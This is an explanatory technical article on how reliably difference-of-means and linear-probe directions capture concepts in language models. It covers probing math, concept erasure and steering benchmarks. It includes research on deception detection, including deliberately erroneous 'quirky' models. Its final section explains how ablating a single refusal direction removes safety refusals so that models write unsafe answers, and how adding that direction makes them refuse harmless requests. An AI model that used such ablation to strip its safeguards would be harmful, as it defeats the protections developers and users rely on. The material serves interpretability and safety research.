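# Reliability of difference-of-means and linear probes for abstract concepts in language models

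## What is a concept direction, and what would make it reliable?

A concept direction is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a concept such as truth, refusal or sadness inside a language model. Researchers find one by comparing the model's internal activity on text that involves the concept with its activity on text that does not. They use the direction to measure how strongly the concept is present while the model processes new text, or they push the model's activity along it to change what the model writes. The method has drawn much interest, partly because a direction that really represented deception would let developers detect lies that aren't apparent from the text.

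Subtracting one average from another always produces a vector, whether or not anything inside the model matches the researcher's label. Determining whether the label fits takes more work, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of concept.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (the "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it, so the last token's vector after layer ℓ is

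h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + MLP_ℓ + Σ_j a_(ℓj)

where a_(ℓj) is the output of attention head j. This is the form that Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, give for Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The running total is the residual stream: every layer reads from it and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token.

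An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a 20-token sentence produces 640 activations, and the researcher has to choose which to use. Most choose the last token because the model processes text from left to right, so only that token's vector can draw on the whole text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), for example, uses the last token at a layer a little less than halfway through the model.

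The choice of token can change the result. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took activations from the punctuation mark at the end of true and false statements. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts might be directions dates to the word vectors of the early 2010s, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to whole models, holding that they represent concepts as directions in activation space, which has one dimension for each number in the activation. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes an activation h as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,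 with one vector for each concept present. A single activation can therefore lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a vector that scores high for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak, and perhaps for the Matterhorn.

Park, Choe and Veitch formalized the idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*. They started from pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, and connected the claim that a linear classifier can measure the concept with the claim that adding a vector can change it. Their theory covers only the last layer, but most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers, for reasons nobody has yet explained.

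In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. They object that much of this work does not treat the hypothesis as falsifiable. The strong version says that every feature is a direction, and it already has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version says only that some features are directions. No experiment can refute it, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out others that are.

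Lee and colleagues propose that a claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. Their best example is a small network that other researchers had trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy on its activations, while classifiers for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The activations held the board information in linear form, but the first attempt had not tried the labels that matched it.

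They also want researchers to state whether each claim concerns formation (a linear classifier can recover the feature from the activations) or use (the model's later computation depends on the feature). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. These distinctions matter because many papers cite the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it for the concept at hand.

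### Extracting a direction and scoring with it

The simplest method is the difference of means. The researcher collects activations at one layer for examples with the concept (positives) and without it (negatives), averages each group, and subtracts:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

Papers also call this DiffMean, mean-diff or mass-mean, and in steering work contrastive activation addition. It involves no training.

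A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The usual kind, logistic regression, turns that sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is high for positives and low for negatives, and w is then used as the concept direction. The two methods can give different directions on the same data, because the probe's w also depends on how the examples vary within each group.

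Three operations follow, and each is one line. Let u = d/‖d‖ be the direction scaled to length 1.

- Projection gives the score of an activation, s = h·u.
- Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, h′ = h + a·d.
- Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction, h′ = h − (h·u)u.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering to induce refusals and ablation to remove them. The strength a is not comparable between papers because they scale the added vector differently. Sadeghi and Becker scale it by the length of the activation it modifies, while *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scales it by a normalising factor for the layer.

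Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The positives are (4, 5), (6, 3) and (5, 7), with mean (5, 5), and the negatives are (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 1), with mean (2, 1). Then d = (3, 4), its length is 5, and u = (0.6, 0.8). Six new examples score as follows.

| New example | Activation | Score h·u |
|---|---|---|
| Positive A | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| Positive B | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| Positive C | (2, 3) | 3.6 |
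| Negative D | (4, 2) | 4.0 |
| Negative E | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Negative F | (2, 0) | 1.2 |

The standard measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the positive scores higher in eight of the nine positive–negative pairs (C scores below D), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

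A second measure, d′ ("d-prime", unrelated to the vector d), is the gap between the two mean scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. The means are 5.8 and 2.2 and the pooled standard deviation is about 1.8, so d′ is 2.0. When both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to about 0.92. Once the groups no longer overlap, moving them further apart increases d′ but leaves AUROC at 1.

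Steering negative F with a = 1 moves it from (2, 0) to (5, 4), the same point as positive A, and raises its score from 1.2 to 6.2. Ablating the direction from A moves A to (1.28, −0.96), where its score is zero.

A probe with a high AUROC can still classify badly. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so it can be 1 on new data even when the threshold chosen on earlier data puts every example in the same class. Most of a probe's flags can also be wrong when the concept is rare. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 might catch 80% of positives while flagging 10% of negatives. If one text in a hundred is positive, only about one flag in thirteen is correct.

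### Three senses of "abstract"

Papers on concept directions often describe their concepts as abstract, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

In psychology, an abstract word refers to something a person can't see or touch. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "table" with "justice" and "love". Psychologists measure the difference by asking people to rate words for concreteness. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026) used such ratings to extract a direction, comparing activations on 2,256 sentences whose target noun scored at least 4 out of 5 with activations on 2,116 sentences whose noun scored 2 or less. In the later layers of four models, concreteness lay largely along one direction, and steering along it made rewritten sentences more literal or more figurative. Even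 a noun's concreteness depends on context, since "window" is concrete in "a broken window" but not in "a window of opportunity".

Opiełka and colleagues instead say that a model represents a concept abstractly if its internal representation stays the same when the wording, language or format changes but the meaning does not. In symbols, f(t(x)) = f(x) for every such change t, where f(x) is the model's representation of input x. They tested relations such as "antonym" by presenting them in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. Summing the outputs of three attention heads gave a vector that came close to meeting this definition. Its average similarity was 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, where 1 would mean identical.

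They found no such vector for "previous" and "next". They scored every attention head by how well its activity grouped prompts by concept, and the best score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations between words. Yet the larger, 70-billion-parameter model correctly answered 98% of questions like "what follows Monday?" So a model can handle a relation well without a single direction that represents it across formats, or at least without one that linear methods can find. Marks and Tegmark use "abstract" similarly, to describe a notion of truth that applies across topics and sentence structures.

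The word can also mean a hidden state, which no single output reveals. Deception is hidden in this sense, whereas a reader can see a refusal such as "I can't help with that" and label it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A false sentence alone does not establish this, because the model may be mistaken, playing a role it was asked to play, or giving an automatic trained response, as with a model that researchers fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. Telling these cases apart requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and Smith and colleagues think that for current models there may be no fact that settles the matter. The labels used to extract a deception direction are therefore in doubt.

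A concept can be abstract in one of these three senses but not in another. "Justice" has no perceptible referent, but the word is easy to spot in a sentence. "Next" has to hold across formats, but it isn't concealed. Some papers use "abstract" even more loosely. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) counts sentiment and truthfulness as abstract concepts, although the sentiment of a review usually shows in its wording. The labels also come from different sources, such as people's ratings, the design of a task, or a guess about what is happening inside the model, and they fail in different ways. Results on "abstract concepts" therefore can't simply be combined. For example, a clean direction for sentiment is weak evidence that one exists for deception.

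### Four senses of "reliable"

"Reliable" is just as ambiguous. A researcher who calls a direction reliable may mean any of the following:

- It classifies new examples of the kind it came from.
- It transfers, so it also classifies examples of a different kind.
- It changes behaviour as predicted when someone steers with it or ablates it.
- It leaves unrelated behaviour alone when someone does so.

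Which of these matters depends on how the direction is used. A monitor that flags deceptive answers must correctly classify text unlike its training data, but it doesn't need to steer the model. A direction used to make a model more honest does have to steer it, and should do so without making the model worse at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic.

Classification is the easiest of the four to achieve, but a probe can beat chance even where the extracted direction depends heavily on the sample of topics. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, collected pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They split the topics into halves, extracted a direction from each half, and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular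 ones. With final-token activations, agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for English but only from 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Their probes beat chance in every language. In the weakest case, the two halves agreed at only 0.10, yet a probe at the same layer reached 62.5% accuracy.

A direction can be repeatable and still be the wrong one. On the Yoruba data, at one layer of a model, Said and colleagues found agreement of 0.94 for a direction that overlapped almost completely (0.997) with sentence length. Control experiments are meant to catch this kind of result.

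Transfer fails when the direction follows a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but correlates differently with it elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark measured one such feature for truth, the probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 assigned to the text. This probability correlated with truth at 0.85 in statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", but at −0.63 in the same statements with "not" inserted. A direction that tracked probability would appear to detect truth very well in the plain statements but would tend to mislabel the negated ones. Transfer also fails when each task has its own direction. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says* (2026) found that task-specific directions for correct answers were close to perpendicular, so a probe for one task is almost useless on another.

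Accurate classification also doesn't imply control, because a probe can read any information in the activations, including information the model never uses. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes such readable features as possibly epiphenomenal, meaning present but without effect on the output. There is decent evidence that ordinary probes rely on them. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the parts of activation space where a change has the most effect on later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering with the probes improved substantially, especially in early and middle layers. The unrestricted probes had relied on directions that help with prediction but have little effect on the model. Sadeghi and Becker found a compatible result using a different method. In all three models they tested, for both truthfulness and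 sentiment, the direction that classified best was not the one that steered best.

Ablation sometimes shows more clearly than a probe whether a model uses a direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), removing a single sentiment direction cost a model 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. A loss of that size would take a model from 90% to about 60% on a two-way task. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't guarantee that steering will correct the model's mistakes. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied language models' errors on medical material. Erasing the decodable information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, a loss specific to that direction, yet adding a fixed direction failed to correct the errors.

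Steering can also succeed where decoding fails. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted difference-of-means vectors for 12 small tasks, such as giving an antonym, in six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the model to right answers even though applying the model's own output layer to its activations did not recover the answer at any intermediate layer. The reverse pattern appeared in 3. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because Nadaf's method looked for the answer word, whereas the vectors seem to carry an instruction to perform the task, and a small nonlinear classifier did recover the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. Still, successful steering clearly does not show that the direction encodes what it brings about. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that steering identifies a way to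 change behaviour, and that the claim that the model "represents honesty" needs more evidence, such as the same vector working on other kinds of data.

Researchers have measured side effects less systematically than the other parts of reliability. Ong and colleagues extracted difference-of-means directions for 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. Depending on the model, 15 to 20 of the directions did not reliably shift the behaviour they were extracted for. The researchers steered with the rest and had another model score all 67 behaviours in the output. Between a third and a half of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20–0.25 on a four-point scale, while random directions moved it by about 0.007.

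The tendency of some behaviours to go together, as thoroughness and length do, explains some of these side effects, but probably not most. A single pattern, roughly elaborate against terse, explained about 64% of the variation in the side effects but at most 10% of the variation in the models' ordinary output. The effects were also asymmetrical. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. We therefore cannot tell from the angle between two directions whether steering with one will affect the other. In these experiments, the best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation.

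A strong push disturbs more than a weak one, so a fair comparison has to hold the disturbance constant. Sadeghi and Becker do this by measuring how much each intervention changes the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and comparing directions only at equal values. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions*, went further and made "reliability" a number. They asked how completely an intervention changes the target property (completeness, C) and how little it changes other properties (selectivity, S), both according to separately trained probes, and combined the two as

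R = 2CS / (C + S)

This average is the harmonic mean, which is lower when the two scores are unequal, so a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 give 0.64 rather than 0.7. The experiments edited how BERT, an older language model, represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and no method tested was reliable at every layer. Grammatical number is about as well defined as a property of text can be, and its labels are undisputed.

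## Does difference of means or a trained probe find the better direction?

The difference of means tends to find a better direction for steering, but a trained probe classifies familiar data at least as well and sometimes much better. Training gives the probe whatever weights best separate the positives from the negatives, and these often include components on which the two groups don't differ. The difference of means leaves such components out, which is why it tends to steer better.

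### Why the best classifier points elsewhere

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The positive examples average 1 higher than the negative examples on x₁ and the same on x₂, so the difference of means is d = (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

Scoring with d uses only x₁. The group means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so d′ is 1. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.76.

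x₂ alone can't tell the groups apart. But it shares much of its noise with x₁, so when x₂ is high, x₁ is probably high too, whichever group the example belongs to. The score x₁ − 0.8x₂ removes that shared noise. It keeps the gap of 1 between the groups, while its variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36 and its standard deviation to 0.6. That gives a d′ of about 1.67 and an AUROC of about 0.88.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method from the 1930s, finds this direction with a formula. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix Σ, which records each number's variance and how the numbers vary together:

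w = Σ⁻¹d, which here points along (1, −0.8)

If the activations in both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC than projection onto the difference of means multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix. Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression finds the same direction in that case, given unlimited data.

Steering with the LDA direction, however, also changes x₂, even though positives and negatives have the same average x₂. Scaled to length 1, the direction is (0.78, −0.62), so adding it to an activation raises x₁ by 0.78 and lowers x₂ by 0.62. If the model uses x₂ for something else, steering changes that as well.

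Brain-imaging researchers had the same problem interpreting classifier weights. They address it by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data, which converts the "filter" used to extract a signal into the "pattern" the signal produces in the activations. In the example, this turns (1, −0.8) back into a multiple of (1, 0). Sadeghi and Becker show that it always recovers the difference of means from the LDA direction.

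Probe weights and the difference of means also differ in real models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would yield the right answer if copied into a run without the reasoning. The probes' weights did not point along the difference between the activations that yielded the right answer and those that did not, partly because the weights also cancel noise. The researchers therefore used the means of the two groups, rather than the weights, to build directions for changing the model's answers.

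LDA's advantage also depends on the noise staying similar in new data. If x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated there, the d′ of the LDA direction would fall to 0.78, while that of the difference of means would stay at 1. In this example, LDA does better only when the correlation is above 0.4.

A further difficulty is estimating Σ. For activations with 4,096 numbers it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with only a few thousand examples it has no inverse. The usual fix adds a constant λ to every variance:

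w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

A small λ corrects almost fully for noise, and a very large λ gives the difference-of-means direction. In the example, λ = 1 gives a direction along (1, −0.4) and a d′ of about 1.39, between the two extremes. Logistic regression has a similar problem when there are few enough examples to separate perfectly and the weights have little or no penalty. It then drifts toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the closest members of the two groups.

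### Belrose's worst-case argument

To steer a model, a researcher needs to change whatever the model relies on, but usually doesn't know what that is. Nora Belrose used this uncertainty to argue for the difference of means in *Diff-in-Means Concept Editing Is Worst-Case Optimal*, a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI.

The researcher has labels for a concept such as truth. Some labels may be wrong, or the model may rely on a related concept, such as what people commonly believe. Belrose assumes that the best linear predictor of the model's own concept has the form β·h + α, with β unknown, and that this predictor has a lower loss on the researcher's labels than any constant guess. The loss must be convex and never rise as the prediction moves toward the correct label. The standard losses for training classifiers meet these conditions.

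It follows that β·d is positive. If it weren't, the predictor's average output would be no higher on positives than on negatives. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every output in a group with the group's average cannot increase a convex loss. Because the positives' average is no higher than the negatives', replacing both with the overall average cannot increase the loss either. This constant guess would therefore do at least as well as the predictor, contradicting the assumption. Conversely, any β with β·d > 0 beats a constant guess after suitable rescaling.

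Adding a unit vector u to the activation changes the model's reading of its concept by u·β. If u has any component perpendicular to d, some permitted β has a large enough component in the opposite direction to make u·β negative, so adding u moves the concept backwards. Only u = d/‖d‖ avoids this for every permitted β.

In the two-number example, suppose the model reads the concept with β = (1, 2). This β predicts the labels poorly (AUROC about 0.60), but β·d = 1, so the assumption holds. A unit push along the difference of means changes the model's reading by +1, while a unit push along the LDA direction changes it by 0.78 − 2(0.62), about −0.47. If the model instead reads along the LDA direction, with β = (1, −0.8), the two pushes change the reading by 1 and 1.28. Under the assumption, a push along the difference of means never lowers the reading, but in this second case its effect is about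 a fifth smaller than the best possible.

This guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, not its size, and applies only to a concept that the model reads linearly at that layer. It also applies to every linear feature that predicts the labels, including confounds. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, pushing along d will raise the model's reading of both length and truth.

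The assumption can also fail outright. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues asked Google's small Gemma 2-2B model about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference of means separated the two sets perfectly, but steering with that direction made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. By Belrose's theorem, this shouldn't happen if refusal depends on a linear reading that also predicts whether the entity is real. Evidently, the model encoded that information, but its refusals didn't depend on it in this way.

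### Erasing a concept with LEACE

The case for the difference of means is stronger when the goal is concept erasure, which changes activations so that no linear classifier can predict the label with a lower convex loss than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens if and only if the groups have the same mean.

Ablating a probe's direction therefore doesn't erase the concept unless that direction matches the difference of means, d. In the two-number example, ablating the LDA direction leaves the group means 0.62 apart along the remaining dimension, and a new probe trained on that dimension would reach an AUROC of about 0.63. Ablating d makes the means equal, but it also discards information unrelated to the concept.

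LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. It first "whitens" the data, rescaling it so that every direction has equal variance and no two are correlated. It then removes the directions that covary with the label and reverses the rescaling. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, a two-way label requires removing only one direction in the whitened space. The whole procedure then reduces to

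h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d, with w = Σ⁻¹d

where μ is the overall mean. So LEACE combines the two vectors: the LDA direction w measures how much to remove, and the difference of means d is the direction in which to remove it.

In the example, with the data centred on zero, LEACE replaces x₁ with 0.8x₂ and leaves x₂ unchanged. It keeps the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts because that part is noise unrelated to the concept. With groups of equal size, the average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for ablating d.

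A concept may still be detectable after the class means are made equal. A nonlinear classifier may find it, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can keep an AUROC above 0.5. For example, if four negatives all score 0 and four positives score 1, 1, 1 and −3, both groups average zero, but the positive scores higher in three quarters of the pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A researcher who checks an erasure by AUROC could therefore conclude that LEACE had failed when it had met the guarantee in its theorem.

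### The early experiments

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested both methods on LLaMA-2 models. They trained probes on statements about cities or numbers, then used the resulting directions to steer the model on a different topic. The model had to label claims about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", as true or false. They added the direction to the activations at the end of false claims and subtracted it for true ones. A score of 0 means that this had no effect. A score of 1 means that the model labelled false claims true as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or labelled true claims false as confidently as it normally labelled false ones.

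| Model and training statements | Logistic regression: false→true, true→false | Difference of means: false→true, true→false |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 |
| 13B, cities and their negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 |
| 70B, cities | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| 70B, cities and their negations | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |

The gap in the 13-billion-parameter model is striking because the probes classified the Spanish claims about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap mostly disappeared, and logistic regression was slightly better at making the model treat true claims as false.

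Part of the gap may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true one. The length of the push along a logistic direction is therefore the length of the push along d multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. If that cosine is 0.3, the logistic push is less than a third as long.

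A high score also does not show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark extracted a difference-of-means direction from text with no factual claims, by contrasting passages ending in a likely word with passages ending in an unlikely one. In the 13B model, this direction scored 0.70 and 0.54, well above the logistic truth directions in the table. Yet probes trained on the same text classified many of the true/false datasets badly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the direction scored well because true claims about Spanish words also tend to be probable text.

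In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) asked which method can recover the right answer when a model gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 "quirky" models that answered correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and made systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by how much it closed the gap between a floor of 0.53 AUROC, set by a probe fitted to Bob's answers, and a ceiling of 0.87, set by a probe fitted to the truth in Alice's prompts.

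On average, difference of means closed 69% of the gap, logistic regression 68%, and LDA 60%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs, which combines the activations for the same question with "true" and "false" appended, did best at 75%. Difference of means beat ordinary logistic regression on all five arithmetic datasets (87% to 74% on addition, for example), but logistic regression did better on several language tasks, including judging whether one sentence contradicts another (83% to 65%).

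Difference of means generalised better from easy to hard questions, but logistic regression generalised better from Alice to Bob when the mix of difficulty stayed the same, closing 81% of the gap compared with 76% for difference of means. These results only weakly support the common belief that difference of means transfers better.

Mallen and colleagues got a clearer result from their causal test. They reflected each activation across the plane perpendicular to the probe's direction, which swaps high scores for low ones, and checked whether the model's answers changed. Difference-of-means directions affected the answers much more than those from logistic regression or LDA, although the effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best.

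### AxBench and a fairer steering test

Those experiments all concerned whether an answer or statement is correct. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods at four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models), with 500 concepts per site. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept. The test texts included decoys that used a related word in a different sense.

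To measure steering, they had a language model give each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. They chose the best steering strength for each method and concept, then tested it on instructions that weren't used to choose it. The comparison included prompting, several kinds of finetuning, and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into thousands of directions without using labels.

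| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoReFT (finetunes a small edit to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
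| LoRA (finetunes a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |

Difference of means and the linear probe tied at detection, but difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored almost four times as high as difference of means, so prompting is a more sensible first choice than either kind of direction for someone who only wants a model to mention a topic.

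The word-count result limits what we can conclude from the detection scores. A classifier given only the words each text contained reached 0.914, so most of these concepts must be detectable from vocabulary. Wu and colleagues took the concept list from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and acknowledge that it favours concepts tied to single tokens over abstract ones.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison in 2026 on truthfulness and sentiment, in three newer models. They varied λ in the formula above in steps, from a nearly full noise correction to the difference of means, rather than comparing only two methods. Their comparison at equal disturbance also removes the doubt about push length in the 2023 results.

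The classification gap was much wider than in AxBench. AUROC peaked at 0.96–0.98 when λ was near the average within-group variance and fell to 0.60–0.89 with the difference of means. The two methods probably tie in AxBench because a concept that appears as a particular word shifts the mean far relative to the noise, so a correction can't improve the result much.

For truthfulness, the direction with λ at that average variance had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best classifier steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between them did 27–56% better. That gain seems to come mostly from extracting the direction from one kind of text and steering on another. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The best steering direction was still closer to the difference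 of means than the best classifier was. The same was true in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept in a separate test.

### Choosing a method, and whether abstractness matters

A trained probe or a regularised LDA direction is better for reading a concept in data like the training data, because it is rarely much worse than the difference of means and sometimes far better. The choice is less clear on unfamiliar data. The noise correction may no longer fit there, but neither method was consistently better on the quirky models. Difference of means also avoids estimating a covariance matrix, which helps when labels are scarce. It is the better default for steering, though a researcher still has to check that the steering works. For erasing a concept, LEACE is better than ablating either direction.

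The two directions differ because of the shape of the variation within each group, and how much that matters for classification depends on how far apart the group means are. None of the formulas contains a term for abstractness. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two methods on two abstract concepts, compassion and honesty. For compassion, the logistic direction and the difference of means were nearly identical, with average cosines of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

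Abstractness could still matter indirectly. Examples of honesty or deception vary widely in topic and wording, and if that variation is large compared with the difference between the means, a noise correction has more to remove. The contrast between AxBench's word-like concepts and truthfulness fits this explanation, but the two studies also differ in their models, texts and ways of combining scores across tokens. None of the experiments varied abstractness while holding these fixed.

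## Is refusal really a single direction?

One direction is enough to control whether many open chat models refuse harmful requests, but other directions work too. The evidence suggests that this direction represents the act of refusing rather than the idea of harm.

### The 2024 result

Refusal is the best-known success of the difference of means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they computed a candidate vector at every layer and token position they considered by subtracting the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing little else, rather than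 the one that classified best.

They then tested the direction on 100 new harmful instructions. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and had a second model judge whether the answer was unsafe. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of these instructions. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models wrote unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, writing that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

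In the largest model of each family, ablating the refusal direction changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic by at most 1.5 percentage points, but lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports larger drops on the same test, of 3.0 to 8.3 points, in a later set of seven models.

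*Does a single direction mediate refusal?* (Leung, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a random direction as a control, because any sufficiently large disturbance might change a model's behaviour. Ablating the difference of means lowered the refusal rate on harmful test prompts from 1.00 to 0.00, while ablating the random direction left it at 1.00. Adding the difference of means raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 0.16 to 0.84. With a random vector of the same length, the rate was 0.09.

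The random-direction control is more informative for addition than for ablation. This model's activations have 1,536 numbers, so ablating a random direction removes on average only 1/1,536 of an activation's squared length. Adding a random vector, however, disturbs the model as much as adding the real one. Leung also tried Gemma 3 1B, but it refused only about 40% of harmful prompts without any intervention, below the minimum he had set in advance for a meaningful test.

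Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They showed that each model they studied has a direction with these effects, but left open whether they had found the best one and whether the finding would hold in larger proprietary models.

### Why refusal is a favourable case

Refusals, unlike deception, are visible in the output. Researchers can detect most of them by matching phrases and check the rest by reading the responses, so they can tell whether an intervention has worked.

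Contrasting examples are also plentiful, since public datasets contain thousands of harmful and harmless instructions. A chat model mostly refuses the harmful ones and accepts the harmless ones. This makes a direction easier to extract but harder to interpret, because the difference of means could represent harm, refusal, or a mixture of the two. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, which is closer to the behaviour, but these labels still match the harm labels on most ordinary prompts.

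Training chat models to refuse seems to change their activations in a fairly simple way. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compared models before and after this training. Much of the change in activations was the same for all prompts, and the main direction of the raw change had a cosine similarity of only 0.18–0.37 with the refusal direction. After subtracting the shared part, the similarity rose to 0.77 in a Llama model and 0.86 in a Gemma model, but only to 0.50 in a Qwen model.

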